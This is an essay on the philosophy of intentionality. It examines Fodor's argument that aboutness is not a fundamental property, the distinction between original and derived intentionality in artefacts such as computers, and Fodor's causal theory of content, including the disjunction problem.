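# Fodor on why intentionality is not fundamental, and original and derived intentionality in artefacts

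## What it is for something to be about something else

In philosophy, intentionality is aboutness, the property that a thought, a sentence or a map has when it stands for something else. People have beliefs about icebergs and write books about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything, to use the examples that introduce the idea in Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987). The technical term has only a slight connection with intending to do something. An intention to visit Paris is about Paris, but so is a memory or dislike of it.

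Philosophers dispute whether aboutness is a basic property of the world. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued that it cannot be, so if it is real it must consist in something else. Philosophers also disagree about whether something people build, such as a computer, can be about something on its own or only because of the people who use it.

### Brentano's thesis

Medieval Scholastic philosophers coined the term "intentionality" from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at. The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived it in 1874 in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, in a passage that Moran (2013), *Intentionality*, quotes in full. Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself": judging means affirming or denying something, and loving, hating and desiring likewise have objects. Readers have usually taken him to claim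 that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing else does. According to Dennett and Haugeland, Brentano concluded from this that aboutness was an irreducible feature of the mental, that nothing physical could have it, and that the mental therefore could not be part of the physical.

Few philosophers now accept that conclusion as it stands, and Moran warns against reading the later debate back into Brentano. Brentano wanted to define the subject matter of descriptive psychology, and he was not asking whether the natural sciences can account for aboutness.

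There are two objections to the thesis as a definition of the mental. The first is that some mental states are not about anything. The philosopher John Searle points out that a vague anxiety need not be, though it is surely a mental state. The second is that some things are about something without being mental, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists pictures, signposts and words as examples. The usual defence is that these get their aboutness from the minds that produce them. This defence is important because the symbols in a computer look like another example.

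### A peculiar relation

Dennett and Haugeland show that aboutness, which looks like a relation between two things, would have to be a strange one, because what a belief is about helps to make it the belief it is. Someone sitting on a chair would be the same person if she stood up, but a belief that a frog is green could not become a belief about a house and still be the same belief.

A belief or desire can be about something that does not exist. People once believed in Poseidon, and a person may want a two-ton diamond though there has never been one. The belief was about Poseidon, not the idea of Poseidon. Sceptics agree that the idea exists, but they do not believe in Poseidon. Similarly, anyone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of it but still lacks the diamond.

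The relation also depends on how one describes its object. If a woman is sitting next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then she is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whatever she may think. But she can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is. The logician W. V. O. Quine called such contexts "referentially opaque" because replacing one name of a thing with another inside them can make a true sentence false. Ordinary physical relations such as distance or collision have none of these features, so an account of aboutness in physical terms would have much to explain.

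### Content and error

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa use "content" for what somebody thinks, asserts, desires or hopes. The content of a thought is more specific than its object. Two people can both think about London, but their thoughts differ in content if one believes the city is crowded and the other believes it is empty.

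Something that has content can be wrong. Suppose an encyclopedia contains the sentence "Nine tenths of an iceberg lies under water", which is roughly true. If a printer's error changes "nine tenths" to "one tenth", the sentence is still about icebergs, but it misrepresents them.

Thoughts can be wrong in the same way. In Adams and Aizawa's example, someone sees a fox at a distance or in poor light and takes it for a dog. The person's mental state means that there is a dog over there, even though a fox caused it. If every state meant whatever caused it, nobody could ever mistake one thing for another. So whatever gives a state its content must allow what the state means to differ from what is actually there, and this is very hard to explain.

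Some things seem to carry meaning without leaving room for error. The British philosopher Paul Grice drew the contrast that most later writers use. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) called the meaning of measles spots natural, because one cannot say "Those spots mean measles, but he hasn't got measles". He called the meaning of three rings on a bus's bell non-natural, because one can say that they mean the bus is full and add that it isn't, since the conductor has made a mistake. He also gave further tests. One can put what the bell means in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), but not what the spots mean. And one can infer from what the bell means that somebody, namely the conductor, meant something by it or should have, while nobody means anything by a rash.

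Smoke and tree rings are the stock examples of natural meaning in the later literature. If smoke in a forest means fire, then there is a fire. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived twelve years, given normal weather. In a very bad year a tree may add no ring, and a forester who counts eleven will then get the age wrong. The mistake is the forester's, because the stump isn't right or wrong about anything.

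Grice then analysed the non-natural kind. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if she intends to produce an effect in an audience by getting them to recognise that intention. He compared two ways of informing a Mr. X that a Mr. Y has been too familiar with Mrs. X. A photograph of the pair would inform Mr. X even if he came across it by accident. A drawing would inform him only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something, rather than as a doodle, so only the drawing has non-natural meaning. But intentions are themselves about things, so the analysis explains what the drawing is about by appealing to the intentions of the person who drew it, and does not explain how those intentions come to be about anything.

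### Original and derived

The drawing is a simple case of *derived* intentionality. Something has derived intentionality if its aboutness comes only from other intentional states, such as the intentions of a writer or a user. It has *original* intentionality if its aboutness depends on no other aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland explain that a line of ink can be about Napoleon because it is a sentence in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate about him. Similarly, "%" means percent and a large red octagon means that drivers must stop, both by convention.

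Thoughts do not seem to need such an arrangement. Adams and Aizawa offer some evidence that thought comes before language. Creatures capable of cognition appear to have evolved before systems of communication, and infants seem to represent a good deal before they understand any language. This order may not hold everywhere. Some researchers have recently tried to explain the meaning of animal signals, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, without deriving it from the contents of the animals' mental states.

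Philosophers use different terms for this distinction. The American philosopher John Haugeland introduced "original intentionality" in *Semantic engines* (Haugeland 1981), and Daniel Dennett kept the term. Searle prefers "intrinsic", meaning aboutness that a state has independently of any observer. On his view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the derived intentionality of language rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain. He also recognises *as-if* cases, and he illustrates all three with thirst. A thirsty person's desire for water is intrinsically intentional. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" has derived intentionality. A dry lawn is an as-if case, because calling it thirsty is a metaphor for its capacity to absorb water, and the lawn has no intentionality of any kind.

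These words draw more than one contrast, though people often treat them as separating only real aboutness from the other sort. The French sentence has a meaning, which a translator can get wrong, while the lawn has none. People easily confuse derived with metaphorical intentionality when they discuss machines. Dennett and Haugeland describe a coin-sorting drinks machine as apparently a textbook case of derived intentionality, and soon afterwards report that believers in original intentionality regard talk of its perceptions as "just metaphor". These descriptions differ because something with derived intentionality, such as a printed book, still has content, even though that content is borrowed.

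Original intentionality also need not be intrinsic. In much of philosophy, an intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, but a state's content might depend on its causal links with icebergs, say, without depending on anybody's thoughts about the state.

Smoke's meaning is also underived in one sense, since nobody gives it that meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* compare the distinction between natural and non-natural meaning with that between derived and underived meaning. Smoke and tree rings plausibly have natural, underived meaning, while the symbols of formal logic have non-natural meaning derived from the logicians who assign it. Thoughts are unusual in having meaning that is underived but can be false, and philosophers who ask where original intentionality comes from are asking about this combination.

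### From an encyclopedia to a chess program

The encyclopedia with the iceberg article has derived intentionality if anything does. Dennett and Haugeland write that it contains information about thousands of things, but only insofar as people designed it for their own use. They then imagine somebody putting all its data into a computer and turning the index into the basis of a system that answers typed questions. A naive user might suppose that there was somebody at the other end. On their account, this would be a mistake, because the system is still a tool. Its aboutness is a by-product of our using it for our own purposes, and its one goal, answering correctly, came from its makers. If the printer's error got into the data, the figure of one tenth would appear on the screen, and it would be odd to conclude that the computer was mistaken about icebergs.

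A puzzle in Haugeland's essay illustrates this borrowing. He imagines an automatic system that prints strings of digits and arithmetical signs, among them "= 5 = 1 ÷". This is gibberish on the usual reading, but if "=" stands for one, "5" for plus, "1" for equals and "÷" for two, the string reads 1 + 1 = 2. With the complete scheme, all six of Haugeland's sample strings become true equations. There are over a trillion ways of assigning the usual meanings to his fifteen symbols, and nothing in the marks themselves singles out one of them, so it seems that an interpreter has to supply the meaning. But the example also counts somewhat against this conclusion. Most of the schemes yield nonsense, and Haugeland argues that one which yields truths reflects a genuine connection between the symbols and the numbers, so users are not entirely free to decide what a computer's symbols mean.

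A chess program has the goal of defeating its opponent, and perhaps of concealing what it "knows". Some of its internal states represent the current position on the board, and some of its processes explore possible continuations, whereas nothing in a printed encyclopedia uses the article on icebergs. Haugeland points out that an explanation of the machine's moves has to mention its internal reasoning, and that there seems to be a right answer about which reasoning it went through on a given occasion. On the view that Dennett and Haugeland describe, the program is still a tool or a toy, its goal is artificial, and the aboutness of its states is derived.

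They call this a "persuasive theme (it is not really an argument)", and add that it has convinced more than a few thinkers that no artefact could have the sort of intentionality that people have. They seem right that it is not really an argument. The aboutness in each case can be traced back to makers and users, but the cases do not identify anything that artefacts must lack, so they give little reason to expect the same verdict on a very different machine. That people made a thing for a purpose is a fact about its origin, and a further premise is needed to show that this limits what its states can be about.

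Haugeland had already addressed this gap in 1981. He described an argument that even a machine that behaved intelligently would be a hollow shell, because a computer's symbols have only "essentially borrowed, hence derivative" meaning. He then asked what original meaning would require. Leaving divine inspiration aside, he thought it must depend on a thing's structure and dispositions in relation to its environment, and it is hard to see how these could be unsuitable in a robot that always acted intelligently. A book does not respond to what is printed in it, which is one reason for crediting its opinions to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them, and revise them in the face of counter-evidence, which suggests that they would be its own.

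A critic can reply that Haugeland has described only how the robot would behave, and that a machine with mere as-if intentionality might behave the same way. Haugeland himself suspected that computers would never get that good. But the critic's reply is only as strong as their account of what the robot lacks, and that account has to explain how humans come to have it. Searle and Fodor both hold that human thoughts have original intentionality, while Dennett believes that human intentionality is as derived as that of books and maps. This leaves the questions of what gives anything original intentionality and whether an artefact can have it.

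## Fodor's argument that aboutness is not a basic property

In a few sentences on page 97 of *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor gives his reason for thinking that aboutness cannot be basic. The book defends the common-sense view that people have beliefs and desires and that these cause their behaviour. In its last chapter, Fodor discusses what he considers the deepest motive for rejecting that view, a feeling that a purely physical world has no place for meaning.

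Fodor imagines physicists finishing their catalogue of "the ultimate and irreducible properties of things". Spin, charm and charge, which physicists use to tell particles apart, will perhaps be on it. Aboutness "surely won't", because "intentionality simply doesn't go that deep". *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) quotes these lines as a good statement of the dominant view in recent years. Fodor adds that it is hard to see how anyone can be a realist about intentionality without being a reductionist "to some extent or other". If things really have intentional properties, these must be identical with properties that are not intentional, or "maybe" supervene on them. *Intentionality and Naturalism* (Stich and Laurence, 1994) gives the last line of the passage as "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else."

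Supervenience is a kind of dependence. The average height of five people supervenes on their individual heights, because the average cannot change unless at least one of them grows or shrinks. The dependence runs only one way, since different sets of heights can have the same average.

### The steps

Fodor does not number his premises, but the argument seems to be this:

1. A finished physics will include a list of the ultimate and irreducible properties of things.
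2. Neither aboutness nor any other intentional property will be on the list.
3. Things have every other real property in virtue of properties on the list, because it is either identical with some of them or supervenes on them.
4. So if aboutness is real, it is identical with, or supervenes on, properties that are not intentional.

Fodor concludes only that if aboutness is real, it consists in something else. He argues separately for the premise that it is real.

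Fodor thinks that aboutness can be real even if it is "really something else". Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, contrasts two episodes in the history of chemistry. Once chemists had the concept of oxygen, they decided that phlogiston, the substance earlier chemists had used to explain burning, had never existed. But when they found that water is H2O, they had more reason to believe in water. Fodor hopes that explaining aboutness in other terms will likewise give us more reason to believe in it.

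The inference from 1–3 to 4 looks valid, but Fodor does little in the passage to defend the premises. Someone who agrees with Brentano, as he is usually understood, will reject one of them, and which one depends on what the list is supposed to contain. If it contains the properties physicists need to explain the behaviour of matter, a follower of Brentano can agree that aboutness will be missing, but will deny that every other real property depends on the listed ones. If it contains every basic property, whoever discovers it, then it is nearly trivial that all other properties depend on the listed ones, but saying that aboutness will be missing is simply saying that Brentano was wrong.

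So the passage is better read as a statement of what physicalism requires than as a proof that Brentano was mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jerry A. Fodor* explains physicalism, which Fodor held throughout his career, as the view that everything is either physical or in some sense determined by what is physical. Many of his contemporaries took it for granted. The philosopher Hartry Field used the name "semanticalism" for the view that facts about meaning are primitive, and Jacob calls that view disreputable. That doesn't show the view is false. The better reason for siding with Fodor is that many properties that once looked special, such as being alive, have turned out to depend on physical ones, and it would be surprising if aboutness were the exception.

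### Why Fodor thinks that aboutness is real

Fodor's argument for realism starts from the success of ordinary explanations in terms of belief and desire. In his best-known example, a stranger phones him in New York from somewhere like Arizona and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says yes, and that he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. Days later, with only that conversation to go on, the stranger goes to meet him at an airport far from New York, and Fodor is there. If Fodor doesn't turn up, a problem with the airline is a likelier explanation than a flaw in the theory that people do what they believe will get them what they want. Fodor remarks that we predict the weather much less reliably.

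Fodor is fairly precise about what this success is supposed to support. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote his three conditions for a scientific psychology to count as endorsing common sense. It must recognise states that can be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or unsatisfied) and that have causal powers, and the generalisations people rely on in everyday life must be largely true of those states. The categories of belief and desire need not survive unchanged. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Fodor suspected that the way people tell one belief from another might be too "vague and pragmatic" for science.

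Nobody doubts that comfortable chairs and Picasso prints exist, although no science has a use for them. Jones and colleagues suggest, on Fodor's behalf, that it matters whether a science recognises beliefs because beliefs are important for what they explain. People still call each other phlegmatic although they no longer think that phlegm has anything to do with it. If talk of beliefs survived only in that way, there would be little point in arguing over whether beliefs exist.

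Dennett (1988), *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, complained that this case "adds up to less than its rhetoric leads one to expect". Dennett pointed out that the doubters had never denied that talk of beliefs and desires is useful. He had praised its predictive power himself, and even Paul Churchland, whom he called the most radical of the critics, had acknowledged it. The doubters wanted an argument from this usefulness to the existence of inner states with definite contents. Dennett found only the tactical advice that since we don't know how to give up beliefs and desires, we had better try to hold on to them.

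He thought the advice was sound and compared it with what happened in genetics. Biologists learned a great deal by assuming that Mendel's genes were straightforwardly real and that each was a stretch of DNA. They may now have to say that, strictly speaking, nothing fits the classical description of a gene, so a theory can predict well and still be wrong about what exists.

Dennett seems right about this, and the airport example does not establish Fodor's full realism. But a theory that reliably enables two strangers to meet at an airport must capture some real pattern, and somebody who doubts that each belief is a separate inner state still faces the question of what that pattern depends on. The argument on page 97 therefore has some force against people whose realism is much milder than Fodor's.

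### Supervenience against reduction

Fodor's call for reduction is odd, because "Special Sciences" (1974), one of his most influential papers, attacks the idea that special sciences such as psychology reduce to physics. Reductionists had hoped to find "bridge laws" linking each kind of thing in these sciences with a kind of thing in physics. If such laws could be found, psychology would eventually turn out to be a branch of physics.

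Fodor accepted that every event a special science describes also has a physical description, but he denied that the physical descriptions of all events of one kind must have anything interesting in common. For example, Stich and Laurence mention Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, which applies to coins, banknotes and wampum (shell beads). A physicist could describe each of these, but "coin or banknote or string of beads or ..." isn't a kind that appears in any physical law. Fodor wrote that the kinds of the special sciences are "wildly disjunctive" from the point of view of physics.

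He thought the same of mental states. As a functionalist, he held that what makes a mental state the kind of state it is are its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever physical stuff realises it. If so, believers in icebergs need not all share a single physical property.

These two positions are compatible if "reduction" means something different in each. In 1974 Fodor rejected a one-to-one match between the kinds of psychology and the kinds of physics. In 1987 he required only that whenever one thing is about another, it is so in virtue of non-intentional facts, which might differ from case to case. A change in how he described the task fits this reading. Stich and Laurence observe that in 1984 he asked for necessary and sufficient conditions for one thing to represent another, but on page 98 of *Psychosemantics* he asks only for sufficient ones. If several different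 arrangements can each give rise to aboutness, we should expect separate sufficient conditions, which may have nothing in common.

But supervenience alone is too weak for Fodor's purposes. As Stich and Laurence show, aboutness would fail to supervene on non-intentional properties only if two things in the same world had all the same non-intentional properties, including location and history, but differed in what they were about. Two things that agree in all those respects are surely the same thing, and a thing cannot differ from itself. So this kind of supervenience holds automatically, and it can hardly be what Fodor was anxious to secure.

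A different definition of supervenience would avoid this triviality, but a follower of Brentano might still be able to accept supervenience so defined. He could hold that aboutness is a basic property that a basic law of nature attaches to brains in certain conditions. What people think would then never differ without some difference in their brains, but aboutness would still be as fundamental as charge.

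Jones and colleagues point out that sufficient conditions are also too easy to find. If something is Fodor's most recent utterance of "Maria Callas", then it represents the singer Maria Callas. This condition is sufficient for the utterance to be about her, but it does nothing to explain why it is.

Fodor therefore needs something stronger than supervenience and weaker than a one-to-one reduction. Certain non-intentional facts must be enough on their own to *make* a state about what it is about. This is the natural reading of his phrase "in virtue of", and he may have written "maybe" before "supervenience" because he was unsure how to put it.

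These facts don't have to be inside the thinker's head either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. A person here and an atom-for-atom double there both say "Water is wet". Most philosophers agree that their beliefs are about different liquids, although nothing in their brains differs. Fodor responded by defining a "narrow" content that the doubles share, because he thought that a scientific psychology should not distinguish between them. But the principle on page 97 excludes only intentional and semantic facts, so he can still appeal to a thinker's surroundings and past.

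### Accepting the conditional and denying that aboutness is real

An eliminativist, who holds that there are no beliefs, can accept Fodor's argument, including its conditional conclusion that if aboutness is real, it is something else. The eliminativist then argues that there is nothing else it could be, so aboutness is not real. The two disagree only about whether anything meets this requirement for realism.

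Jacob traces this disagreement to Quine, who thought that one must choose between physicalism and realism about intentionality. Unlike Brentano, Quine chose physicalism, keeping talk of belief and desire for daily life but excluding it from any description of what the world is ultimately like. Fodor wanted to show that the two views are compatible. Jacob adds that Quine never quite decided whether mental states were unreal, like phlogiston, or real, like water. Paul and Patricia Churchland decided they were unreal, and are the eliminativists Fodor most often argues against.

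The eliminativist needs the premise that aboutness cannot be anything else. The usual evidence for this is that philosophers have tried and failed to say what aboutness is. *Psychosemantics* gave its name to these attempts. According to a post on the Brains blog, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught for decades, said it was accepted wisdom there that the work had failed. The writer disagreed and thought the theories had made important progress without solving every problem.

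Even if the project has failed, eliminativism does not follow. A reader who commented on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reported that the philosopher William Lycan speaks of a "dismal history of failure" and regards it as the best argument for dualism. Someone who reasons this way keeps aboutness and adds it to the list of basic properties. Others now look for the source of aboutness in consciousness. So the lack of success can be taken as evidence against realism, as evidence that aboutness is basic, or as a sign that the problem is hard.

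Fodor rejected eliminativism because of what would follow if it were true. If his wanting something is not literally responsible for his reaching for it, he wrote, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world". This argument is weak as it stands, since a terrible conclusion can still be true. A better version compares the evidence for each claim. The evidence that people have beliefs includes an enormous number of successful predictions. The evidence that nothing non-intentional could amount to a belief is that a small number of philosophers have not found such a thing in several decades. When two claims conflict, it is reasonable to give up the one with less evidence, which here seems to be the eliminativist's.

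### Salt that points at dissolving

A different reply is that aboutness, or something very like it, may belong on the physicists' list of basic properties. The philosophers U. T. Place and George Molnar both argued that physical dispositions have the features that philosophers since Brentano have treated as marks of the mental. Salt's solubility is a disposition *towards* dissolving, even if the salt never gets wet and so never dissolves, just as somebody can want a two-ton diamond that never exists. If Place and Molnar are right, then charge, one of Fodor's own examples of a basic property, is also directed at something, because it is a disposition to attract and repel.

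Defenders of Fodor might answer that "directed at" only describes what the salt would do in water. They may be right, but the reply is not decisive, because a belief's being about water might also consist in what the believer would do.

A better answer is that salt cannot be mistaken. A crystal that fails to dissolve because the water is already saturated has not made an error, as a person does who takes a fox for a dog. Place and Molnar may have shown that one feature of aboutness, being directed at what need not exist, is common in nature. But they have not shown that physics includes states with contents that can be false, which are what Fodor wants to explain. His second premise should therefore say that no property on the list involves content that can be true or false. The objection does not refute this version, and Fodor might even welcome the idea that physical properties already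 have directedness, since he would then have less to explain.

### Would it be a disaster if nobody could explain aboutness?

Stich and Laurence attack the sense of urgency surrounding the argument. Fodor once said that if nobody could give an account of the role of the intentional in the physical world, "we should stop spending the taxpayer's money" on a psychology that relies on it. Stich and Laurence ask what "naturalising" the intentional would have to mean for failure to have such consequences. They require that failure lead to something dreadful, such as there being no beliefs, and that there be some reason to think failure is likely. They go through the candidate meanings and claim that none meets both requirements.

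Naturalising aboutness might mean defining it in other terms. But pigs exist even though nobody can define "pig" without using words for pigs, so the lack of such a definition would not show that aboutness is unreal. Fodor is badly placed to object, because he had argued for years that hardly any words have definitions. Naturalising aboutness might instead mean discovering its hidden essence, as chemists did for water. But couches and famines exist too, and nobody expects to find a hidden essence for either.

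Stich and Laurence argue that the consequences of a failure of supervenience depend on what aboutness is supposed to supervene on. If it is the thinker's present, internal, physical state, the Twin Earth case suggests that supervenience fails, but this would not be a catastrophe, because the same is true of other things that exist. A perfect copy of a Picasso is not a Picasso, and a perfect forgery of a $100 bill is not a $100 bill, though each matches the original atom for atom. Some natural things are like this too. If explorers on Mars found a molecule exactly like the HIV virus but with no ancestors on Earth, Stich and Laurence say it would not be HIV. Yet HIV exists, it kills people, and there are probably laws about what it does to their cells. If the supervenience base instead includes every non-intentional property, failure would be a catastrophe, but it is also impossible, for the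 reason given earlier.

Finally, they consider a world that matches ours in every non-intentional respect but in which trees have beliefs, or in which the American politician Dan Quayle has no thoughts. Such a world seems logically possible, but they see no reason why its mere possibility should cast doubt on whether anybody in our world has beliefs.

Their examples are convincing against the demand for definitions and hidden essences. They are less damaging to the argument on page 97, because every one of them is a property that things have in virtue of something else. A canvas is a Picasso because Picasso painted it, and this is a fact about its history. That one cannot find the fact by examining the canvas shows only that one was looking in the wrong place. A counterexample to Fodor's third premise would have to be a real property that is neither basic nor dependent on anything more basic,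 and Stich and Laurence do not offer one. (A $100 bill is also an awkward example for this purpose. Part of what makes it money is what people believe and intend, so aboutness is already in the picture.)

Their comparison of worlds comes closer. If there could be a world just like ours except that nobody in it thought anything, the non-intentional facts would not be enough to make anybody think. But such a world would have to be really possible, not merely describable without contradiction. Stich and Laurence decline to pursue this stronger kind of possibility, which they expect to lead to "a metaphysical swamp", and they see no reason to take such worlds seriously until somebody argues that they are possible in that sense. Fodor would agree with them on this point.

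Fodor's writing often combines two separate claims: that aboutness depends on something non-intentional, and that philosophers must either say what it depends on or give up intentional psychology. Biologists had good reason to think that heredity depended on something physical long before they could say what, and they would have been foolish to stop believing in heredity in the meantime. *Mentalese semantics and the naturalized mind* (2004) rejects Fodor's own theory of content on the grounds that it presupposes what it should explain, but holds that intentional psychology can survive under a broader naturalism than his. Someone can take that position and still accept that aboutness is not basic.

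### Nonfundamental does not mean derived

Aboutness can depend on more basic facts without always being derived from something else that has it. A printed sentence about icebergs gets its aboutness from something that already has aboutness, whereas in Fodor's view a thought about icebergs gets it from facts that have none. Speaks also separates these issues. After distinguishing original from derived intentionality, he treats whether original intentionality can itself be explained as a further question.

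| | Original (depends on no other aboutness) | Derived (depends on other aboutness) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fundamental** | Human thought, according to Brentano as usually read | Nothing, since derived aboutness always depends on something else |
| **Nonfundamental** | Human thought, according to Fodor | A printed sentence, a street map, the fuel gauge in a car |

Derived intentionality is always nonfundamental, which is probably why people confuse the two, but original intentionality can be nonfundamental too. Brentano and Fodor agree that human thought has original intentionality but disagree about whether it has a further explanation.

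Jacob describes Fodor's mental symbols as having "primitive or underived" intentionality, and Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, list among his commitments that mental representations are "the basic bearers of content". Both descriptions are correct but can mislead, because "primitive" and "basic" here mean only that the symbols' content is original, not that content is one of the ultimate properties of things.

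"Human thought" in the table is also slightly imprecise. Fodor believed that people think in an inner language, and that to believe that cows are blue is to stand in a certain relation to an inner sentence that means that cows are blue. As Jacob explains, the content of the belief therefore depends on the content of the sentence, which depends on the contents of the simple symbols for *cow* and *blue*. Under a strict reading of the definition, only the simple symbols have original intentionality. But these dependencies are all within one thinker and nobody has to interpret the symbols, so this is very different from a sentence that gets its meaning from a reader or writer.

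### What follows for artefacts

The premises concern a list of basic properties and what it takes for anything else to be real. They do not mention neurons, carbon or living things, so they apply to a computer as much as to a brain. If some set of non-intentional facts is enough to make a state be about icebergs, it is enough wherever those facts obtain, including in something people built. Fodor's functionalism lends support to this idea, since he held that what makes something a particular mental state does not depend on what it is made of.

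If Fodor is right, even people have aboutness because of how non-intentional things are arranged and related to their surroundings. This removes one reason for denying original intentionality to artefacts, which is that engineers only rearrange matter and so might seem unable to add aboutness if it were a basic ingredient of minds.

The argument gives no reason to think that any actual machine has original intentionality, though. Original intentionality might depend on facts that a machine could easily share, such as causal connections with icebergs. It might also depend on a history of natural selection, which a newly built machine would lack however closely it resembled a living thing. Whether artefacts have original intentionality therefore depends on which facts matter, and Fodor proposed that these are causal relations between a mental symbol and the things it stands for.

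## A cow mistaken for a horse: Fodor's causal theory of content

Suppose a woman sees a cow in a field at dusk and thinks it is a horse. On Fodor's view, her thought contains a symbol in an inner language, and the symbol means *horse*. The symbol is presumably some pattern of activity in her brain. If aboutness is not basic, some non-intentional facts must make that pattern stand for horses, even when a cow causes it.

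Philosophers call each occurrence of a symbol a *token* of it. By convention, "horse" with quotation marks refers to the inner symbol, and the word without them refers to the animal.

### The simple causal theory

Fodor starts from what he calls the crude causal theory. On this theory, as Robert Cummins explains in *Covariance II*, a token of a symbol denotes whatever caused it, and the symbol itself expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens. So "horse" means *horse* because horses reliably cause people to token it.

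The causal theory has advantages over the older idea that a representation resembles what it represents. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, pointed out that resemblance is symmetric but representation isn't. A sitter resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, but she does not represent it. Resemblance also fails to single out individuals, as causation can. However alike two tigers look, if one of them made a set of tracks, the other didn't. Causation is also part of the natural order, if anything is.

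But cows also cause "horse", at least at dusk. Fodor calls tokens with the wrong sort of cause "wild", and a causal theorist would like to count these as mistakes. If both horses and cows at dusk cause "horse", however, the symbol correlates more closely with horses-or-cows-at-dusk than with horses. Anyone who reads content off such correlations should conclude that it means *horse or cow at dusk*, in which case the woman by the field was right. The same reasoning would turn any error into a truth about something more complicated. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

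It doesn't help if she rarely makes this mistake. Cummins notes that we can always describe the circumstances in enough detail to make the wrong cause a reliable one, and some people systematically mistake shrews for mice.

Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, observe that the problem also arises without mistakes. A saddle or the question of what jockeys ride may make someone think of horses. Neither thought is an error, but "horse" does not mean *horse or saddle or question about jockeys*.

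In 1984 Fodor examined two solutions by colleagues and rejected both. The American philosopher Fred Dretske had proposed that a symbol gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only horses set it off. Later tokens with other causes would be false. Fodor replied that learning has no clear end point. More importantly, a cow passing at dusk during the lessons would also have set off "horse", so the training linked the symbol to horses-or-cows-at-dusk. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the pupil, but then the teacher's intentions fix the content, and these are already about horses.

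Dennis Stampe, who began the recent work on causal theories, appealed instead to normal conditions. On his account, a symbol means whatever causes it under normal conditions, which exclude bad light. Fodor asked why a symbol that means *horse* in good light should mean the same thing in bad light. He also doubted that one can say which conditions are normal without bringing in a purpose. His example was a coin in his pocket, whose width varies with both the air temperature and his body heat. Nothing makes one of these what the coin represents and the other a background condition. A thermometer seems different only because people made it to measure air temperature. Fodor still hoped that there might be natural purposes that don't depend on anybody's intentions, which is the idea behind theories based on biological function, but by 1987 he had a different solution.

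### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's new idea in *Psychosemantics* was that the link between cows and "horse" depends on the link between horses and "horse", but not vice versa. Nobody can mistake a cow for a horse without having some way of thinking about horses, but somebody could think about horses all her life and never make that mistake. Fodor wanted to capture this asymmetry in causal terms, without mentioning mistakes or thinking.

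As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, "X" means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If Ys, which are not Xs, actually cause "X"s because they are Ys, then their doing so depends on Xs causing "X"s, and not the other way round.
3. The dependence is synchronic, which means that it holds among the causal links as they are at a given time, whatever their history.

Fodor's laws allow exceptions. In his lecture *A Theory of Reference*, Hilary Putnam compares them to a geologist's generalisation that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum lie below those of another. The law about horses can therefore hold even if some horses go unnoticed.

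We can test whether the woman's symbol meets the conditions by breaking each link in turn. If cows stopped causing "horse", perhaps because she got better glasses or learned to look for horns, horses would still cause it, so the horse link does not depend on the cow link. If instead the sight of a horse, with its long face and mane, no longer caused "horse", a cow at dusk would not cause it either, because the cow did so only by looking like a horse. The cow link therefore depends on the horse link, so "horse" means *horse*, and the woman tokened it falsely when she saw the cow.

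If a symbol really did mean *horse or cow*, neither its link to horses nor its link to cows would depend on the other. A farmer might have such a symbol for the animals that share a certain pasture. She could stop applying it to cows and still apply it to horses, or the reverse. The theory therefore distinguishes a disjunctive meaning from a simple meaning with errors.

The requirement that the dependence be synchronic excludes cases in which one link merely gave rise to another. After Pavlov's training, a bell makes a dog salivate only because food already did, but salivation does not mean *food*. The food was necessary for establishing the bell's effect, but once established, that effect no longer depends on the food from moment to moment.

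In a stranger example from Cummins, every child in a tribe must learn to catch a mouse for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. One girl, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one. Shrews set off an inner symbol in her, and Cummins thinks the symbol means *mouse*, because a mouse is what she is training to catch. Yet mice would have no link with her symbol if she had not practised on shrews, and she would never have practised on shrews if she did not need to catch a mouse. Fodor replied that only her present dispositions matter to what the symbol means.

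Cummins finds this reply ad hoc, but it seems reasonable in general, since a child can learn what horses are from a picture book without meaning *picture*. It is less clear that the reply gives the right answer about Broomhilda. She can't tell mice from shrews, so her present dispositions don't seem to single out mice.

### Robustness, and the charge that meaning is everywhere

Fodor revised the theory in *A Theory of Content* (1990), giving a central place to what he called the robustness of meaning. In *Naturalizing Meaning*, Rønning (2008) explains this as the intuition that a concept means what it does regardless of what causes it to occur. Horses, cows at dusk, saddles and questions can all make someone token "horse", which means *horse* in every case.

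Robustness then became a condition. *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy* (Aydede, 1997) discusses a version in which things other than Xs must actually cause some tokens of "X". A symbol that only horses ever caused would not meet this condition, however reliably they caused it. Real thinkers meet it easily, strange as it may look, because people often think about horses when there are none around.

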